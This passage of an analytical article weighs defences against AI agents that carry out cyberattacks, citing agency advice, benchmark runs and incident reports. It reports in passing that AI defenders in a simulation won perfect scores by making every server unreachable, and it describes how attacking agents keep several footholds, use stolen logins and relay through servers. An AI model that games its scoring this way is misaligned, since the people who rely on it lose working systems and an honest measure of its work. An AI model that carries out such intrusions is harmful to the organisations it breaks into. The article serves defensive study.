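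The percentages in the table measure time, not progress, since an attacker may take the most valuable data early or late. Cutting off one machine achieves little if the attacker already controls another. A similar attack on a monitored company might take longer than the Zero Energy runs did.

Automatic containment will also disconnect some healthy machines, because some alerts are false. Losing a dispatcher's PC for 15 minutes is a nuisance, but the business can't run without its booking server. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has proposed judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that test, Marlow could let software isolate office PCs overnight but have it wake the technician before disconnecting anything customers depend on.

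### Measures and the abilities they counter

Nearly all the measures the NCSC and CISA recommend are old. AI has changed the reasons for them, because each one now has to work against a fast, patient attacker that makes fewer mistakes with each new model.

**Less internet exposure** counters exhaustive search. Suppose Marlow has 40 services reachable from the internet, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use. A human with time to examine five of them has about a 10% chance of finding a way in, while an agent that examines all 40 has a 55% chance. If Marlow cuts the number to ten, the agent's chance falls to 18%, but the human's stays the same because the human still has time to examine only five.

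Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach down to what people need for their jobs, since agents have the time to search forgotten subdomains, old interfaces and even archived copies of a company's website. The NCSC puts internet-facing systems first on its list for the same reason. If such a system is too old to scan, patch or monitor, the agency advises replacing or removing it, and assuming until then that somebody may already have broken in (KBY Technologies).

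**Faster patching** protects against exploits that attackers build from patches. If Marlow installs updates once a month and attackers need a day to write an exploit, each flaw stays open to attack for about 14 days on average. If Marlow installs updates within 12 hours, it fixes the flaw before the exploit is ready. The NCSC now asks for patching within hours on internet-facing systems.

Patching quickly will be hard. Horne observed in November that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. A hurried patch can also break something. Reducing exposure first makes patching more manageable, because a company with ten exposed services can test and install urgent updates for all of them, while one with forty may have to choose which to update.

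**Removing stored credentials** leaves less for an agent to find when it reads through everything it can access. The ransomware attacker's agents found passwords in the company's source code, where a human intruder might have given up looking. The NCSC warns that a forgotten key that once went unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Passkeys and other strong forms of two-step login also help because a stolen password alone is then not enough to log in.

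**Segmentation** divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, which makes lateral movement harder. After each move, an agent has to work out again where it is and what it can reach. Kimi-K3's performance on RangeBench fell most at this step when it had no list of targets. But segmentation tends to slow the best models rather than stop them. The Astra models crossed the boundaries between the corporate, management and research parts of Zero Energy's network.

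It also has to cover traffic between neighbouring machines. In the attack on the internet provider, the first server could not connect directly to the attacker, who turned another server into a relay within minutes. CISA advises giving public-facing devices access only to the internal resources they need, which would have left the attacker fewer neighbouring servers to use as relays.

**Enforced review of code changes**, such as the branch protection that blocked the ransomware attacker's backdoors, counters an agent that has a legitimate user's rights. If a second person must approve each change, an attacker can't make one with a single stolen login. But an attacker with two stolen logins could approve their own change, so approval should require something an agent can't copy out of a file, such as a physical security key.

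**Revoking all of an attacker's access at once** counters an agent's ability to maintain several ways in. Suppose an attacker has five ways in, and agents check them every ten minutes and replace any that have stopped working. If Marlow's technician closes one every half hour, the agents replace each one before the next is closed. If the technician closes all five in the same minute, the agents have no access left to use for creating new ones.

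The technician has to find all five first. The AI defender at the simulated technology company missed the monitoring system, and the attacker used its logs to get back in. CISA's advice to keep logs on a separate platform and protect them from tampering would give defenders trustworthy records for finding every way in and make it harder for an intruder to use those records.

**Monitoring the organization's own AI services** helps defend against attackers who run agents at the victim's expense. The bill is an unreliable warning, since the median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, which could easily go unnoticed in a company's monthly spending. Defenders do better to track which accounts use the models, from where and at what hours. A spending limit on each account would at least stop an attacker from funding a long campaign with a stolen key.

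CISA also recommends watching for bursts of activity, but a simple limit on command rate won't catch every agent. In one of Unit 42's cases, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. When a human was in control, the median gap was 23.9 seconds, so the agent was perhaps twice as fast. Another campaign ran more than 8,000 commands, but over 12 days, averaging fewer than 30 an hour. A limit low enough to flag that rate would probably also flag the company's own administrators.

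### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Chismon argued in the NCSC's September post *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, because the absence of an attack doesn't show that the defence was any good. Attackers also usually lose little when an attempt fails, while a defender's bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

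The AI defenders that earned perfect scores by making every server unreachable bear out the part about mistakes.

Chismon's claim about clear signals is less convincing for the later stages of an attack, where GTG-1002's agents and those that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied often misjudged their own results. An attacker who wants to get in and encrypt everything has the clear signals he describes, but a spy has no clear signal of whether a document is important.

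The NCSC's annual review predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the environment and can put sensors in it, change it, and decide what behaviour is acceptable. An agent that has spent ten hours mapping Marlow's network can lose most of that work if the technician changes the passwords and moves the file server. The review adds that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment.

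The NCSC's two positions are compatible. Chismon was describing the short term, when automated defence isn't mature enough to rely on. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts, and otherwise improving security "the traditional way". The review describes an advantage that defenders could have if they organize themselves to use it.

Defenders can also avoid some of Chismon's problem by attacking their own systems. A defender who sends an agent to look for flaws gets the same clear signals as an attacker, and can run the agent on a copy of the system, where a mistake harms nobody, as AISI did with its research platform. The British government's Project DROMOS, which planned to test frontier models on government networks for four weeks, expanded into live systems and found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical (Martin).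 Fixing these flaws runs into the political problems Flake describes, because a repair may need a budget, a weekend of downtime and the agreement of a department that wants to keep its old software.

Others think attackers are already ahead. *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Unit 42 considers organizations unprepared for what is coming. Unit 42's parent company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells products and services that help organizations prepare, but Unit 42's investigators also see many breaches.

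The incident record is inconclusive. On 22 September, Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws vendors were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and CISA then reported numerous American incidents.

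These statements can both be true, because a rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't necessarily a rise in attacks. If a gang that used to break into 100 companies a year by hand now breaks into the same number with ARTEX, AI-assisted attacks go up by 100 and the number of victims stays the same. Neither agency has published a count that separates additional attacks from those that would have happened without AI. The September comparison also came too early to include most of ARTEX's effects, since ARTEX spread mainly in the autumn.

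The evidence so far shows that attackers have adopted agents quickly, but it does not yet show that defenders are losing more often. Attackers probably have the advantage for now against organizations with neglected systems, because agents can find weaknesses with little effort and repairs are slow. No published figures show that the position has worsened for organizations that patch within hours and have staff on duty overnight. Better evidence would be the share of attempted intrusions that succeed and how far intruders get before somebody stops them, but companies rarely report failed attempts.
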